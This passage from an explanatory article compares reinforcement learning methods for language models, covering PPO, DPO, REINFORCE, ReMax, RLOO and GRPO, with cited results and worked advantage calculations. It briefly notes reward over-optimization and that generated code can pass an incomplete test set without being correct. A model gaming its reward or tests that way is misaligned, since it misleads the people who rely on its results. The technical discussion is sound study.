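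A better reward model didn't reliably produce a better policy. A 13B reward model trained on a mixture of datasets scored 79.8 on RewardBench, compared with 61.0 for the one trained on UltraFeedback alone, but the policy trained with it had a slightly lower average score (61.6 against 62.2). The 70B reward model mainly improved grade-school math accuracy, which rose from 53% to 58%.

PPO can also train on prompts that have no labels. Training with 70B reward models on prompts from the math test's training set raised accuracy from the SFT model's 46% to 62%. But adding math and code prompts to a general mixture didn't help, and with Llama 3 8B it lowered the average from 65.8 to 58.9. This shows that PPO could still perform badly in 2024, even with an implementation that had worked on another model.

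### The price of the extra point

A 13B PPO run on UltraFeedback took three days on a pod of 256 TPUs, and training the reward model took about another 10 hours. DPO took 9 hours. If the runs used pods of the same size, PPO and its reward model together needed about nine times as much compute as DPO for a gain of 1.2 points. Generating answers took more than 95% of PPO's training time.

Ivison and colleagues cut a PPO run from 60 hours to 12 by generating answers to 512 prompts at a time instead of 64, which lowered the average score from 61.7 to 61.1. The slower run has the same setup as the one that scored 62.2 in the main comparison, so a difference of half a point may be ordinary variation between runs. Half a point is a large share of PPO's lead on a single dataset, so its consistent advantage across five datasets is better evidence than its lead on any one of them.

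The faster version failed at first because the value model's predictions came from weights that were several updates old. This severely destabilized training until the team recomputed the predictions for each minibatch. Training for more than one pass over the prompts sometimes made a run collapse, and reusing a batch of answers for several updates was also unstable. But the team's PPO needed neither reward normalization nor a moving reference model, and it worked with batches of 64, the size that had failed in Xu and colleagues' code experiments. The settings that make PPO work on one task are therefore not always needed on others.

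Lambert called the finished models "extremely yappy and a little unhinged" despite their high AlpacaEval scores, and said the team had less success applying PPO to other base models. He also reported that prominent friends in the field considered the open tools for large-scale RLHF largely broken.

### The argument that PPO is more than a language model needs

Two groups replaced PPO's value model with something simpler but still sampled responses from the language model during training, which DPO does not do. Li and colleagues proposed ReMax in October 2023, and a Cohere team tested older methods in *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024).

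Ahmadian and colleagues argued that PPO solves problems that fine-tuning doesn't have. In many reinforcement learning tasks, the policy starts from random weights and its updates are noisy enough to wreck it. A fine-tuned language model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens, so its updates are steadier. The reward model also scores only finished answers, so a program can treat the whole answer as one action instead of estimating an advantage for every token. This is how REINFORCE, a method from 1992, works:

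$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[(R(x,y) - b)\,\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $R(x,y)$ is the KL-penalized reward of the whole answer and $b$ is a baseline, the reward one would expect for this prompt. Answers that beat the baseline become more likely, and the others become less likely. In PPO, the value model supplies the expectation, but there are cheaper ways to estimate it:

- In ReMax, the baseline is the reward of a "greedy" answer, which the policy writes by choosing its most likely token at every step. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) traces the method's name to REINFORCE and argmax, the operation that picks the largest value.
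- In REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), the policy writes $k$ answers to each prompt, and each answer's baseline is the average reward of the other $k-1$.

Suppose four answers to a prompt have rewards of 1.0, 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5. For the second answer, RLOO's baseline is the average of the other three rewards, 1.0, so its advantage is +1.0. The four advantages are −0.33, +1.0, +0.33 and −1.0. If the greedy answer scored 1.2, ReMax would use that score as the baseline and give the second answer an advantage of +0.8.

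Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) report in *ReMax* that their method used about 46% less GPU memory than PPO for a 7B model, close to the 42% that the earlier memory count implies. Their Mistral 7B model won 94.8% of AlpacaEval comparisons and scored 7.74 on MT-Bench. Zephyr, trained with DPO from the same base model, scored 90.6% and 7.34. The two projects' training differed in more than the algorithm, so the scores only show that this kind of online training could compete with DPO.

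Ahmadian and colleagues took PPO apart to test their argument. Raising $\lambda$, which makes the advantages rely less on the value model, improved the reward at every step, and $\lambda = 1$ was best. PPO's clipping affected less than 5% of the loss per batch on average, and removing it did no harm. They then compared whole methods on summaries and dialogue, with GPT-4 judging the answers against those in the datasets:

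| Win rate | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 answers per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| RAFT, 4 answers per prompt | 73.2% | 42.1% | 63.3% |
| REINFORCE, running-average baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

RLOO beat RAFT and held up better when the researchers added noise to the rewards.

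PPO's poor result on Llama may come from a faulty run, since its dialogue answers averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO and 104.4 for DPO. Huang and colleagues' 6.9B PPO model had won nearly 80% of comparisons on the same summarization task, though with GPT-3.5 as the judge. Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments are good evidence that an open group could do without the value model, but weaker evidence that a well-run PPO would lose. They also had no human judges and did not study reward over-optimization.

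### GRPO and checkable rewards

Most open training dropped the value model after attention moved to tasks with checkable answers, such as math problems with known solutions and programs with tests. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) surveys this approach, usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Tulu 3's training ended with an RLVR stage after DPO.

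The best-known algorithm for RLVR is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and used for its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and computes each one's advantage from the group's rewards:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Every token in answer $i$ gets the same advantage. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) describes this as GRPO's only difference from PPO, since GRPO keeps the clipped objective and the KL penalty. For the four rewards above, the mean is 1.25 and the standard deviation is 0.56, so the second answer's advantage is about +1.34. Without dividing by the standard deviation, it would be +0.75, which is 3/4 of RLOO's value, so GRPO and RLOO are closely related.

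When a checker replaces the reward model, GRPO needs only a policy and a reference model, so it uses about as much memory as DPO.

### PPO against GRPO in 2026

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports that open projects have largely abandoned critics, also called value models, since DeepSeek-R1. But *Branching Policy Optimization* (2026) still calls PPO the dominant choice for training agents (models that act over many steps). *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) also reports that methods with value models learn more from each sample. The disagreement is partly over names, since some researchers count GRPO as a variant of PPO.

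Wei and colleagues ran the most controlled comparison so far, with more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them on language models. They gave both methods the same objective and changed only how they estimated advantages. They explain the results by how closely an update from a batch of $B$ answers points in the best direction, measured as a cosine:

$$\text{expected cosine} \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

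Here $c$ is how closely the method's average update points in the right direction, and $\nu$ is the update's noise. A larger batch reduces the effect of noise but can't raise the result above $c$. PPO's value model lowers the noise, but its errors can turn the average update away from the right direction.

Suppose PPO has $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 500$, and GRPO has $c = 0.95$ and $\nu = 2{,}000$. With 100 answers per batch, PPO's updates score 0.33 and GRPO's 0.21. With 4,000 answers, PPO scores 0.75 and GRPO 0.78.

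In the training runs, PPO did better with small batches, and GRPO matched or beat it with large ones. On math problems with a 3B model, the best version of PPO beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points at batch sizes of 4 and 16, while GRPO beat or tied every version of PPO at 1,024 and above. On longer tasks, in which a 4B model worked in a computer terminal, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at the smaller batch sizes, and the methods tied at 2,048. PPO with 128 answers per batch matched GRPO with 512 using about a quarter of the compute (91 GPU-hours against 342). At 2,048, GRPO matched PPO with 18 to 29% less compute.

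Small budgets therefore favor PPO. The experience of 2023 seemed to suggest otherwise, but Wei and colleagues used a different version of PPO. They trained the value model before the policy and gave it the reference solution or the grading tests. They also adjusted $\lambda$ to the length of the answer, so that the actual reward still had some influence on even the earliest tokens. The terminal results come from a single training run per setting.

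The adjustment to $\lambda$ suggests that the older recipes relied too heavily on the value model. With $\lambda = 0.95$ and an answer of 300 tokens, the actual outcome has a weight of $0.95^{299}$, or about $2 \times 10^{-7}$, in the first token's advantage. Nearly everything else depends on the value model's predictions. The setting in which Wei and colleagues relied most on the value model gave the outcome a weight of about $4.5 \times 10^{-5}$, and GRPO overtook PPO most often in that setting. MOSS-RLHF had used $\lambda = 0.9$, which relies on the value model even more than 0.95 does, while AlpacaFarm had used 1. Reliance on the value model can't fully explain the early failures, because Ivison and colleagues got good results with 0.95.

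### What a checkable reward removes

When a program checks the answers, a group doesn't have to buy preference labels, train a reward model or keep one in memory. A long wrong answer gets the same zero as a short one, so the policy gains nothing from length alone. Scores also don't drift between kinds of task. Over-optimization is less of a risk, although generated code can still pass an incomplete set of tests without being correct.

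Generating answers still takes most of GRPO's GPU time, about 80% in Wei and colleagues' terminal runs. An all-or-nothing reward also creates a new problem, because if all sixteen answers to a hard question are wrong, every advantage is zero and GRPO learns nothing.

Bugs like those of 2023 still occur. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compares GRPO with fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers, using one H100 GPU per run. GRPO reached about 93% on a sample of 500 grade-school math problems, compared with 91 to 92% for fine-tuning and 88% for the starting model. A GRPO training run took 15 to 27 GPU-hours, versus 480 for StackLLaMA. But the project's total compute also includes a failed GRPO attempt and fine-tuning runs that the team discarded after fixing an end-of-sequence problem. That problem resembled the end-token errors that Huang and colleagues had described.

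A program can't check the answers to most chat requests, so training on them still requires preference data. Ivison and colleagues' results suggest that choosing this data well matters more than choosing between DPO and PPO.
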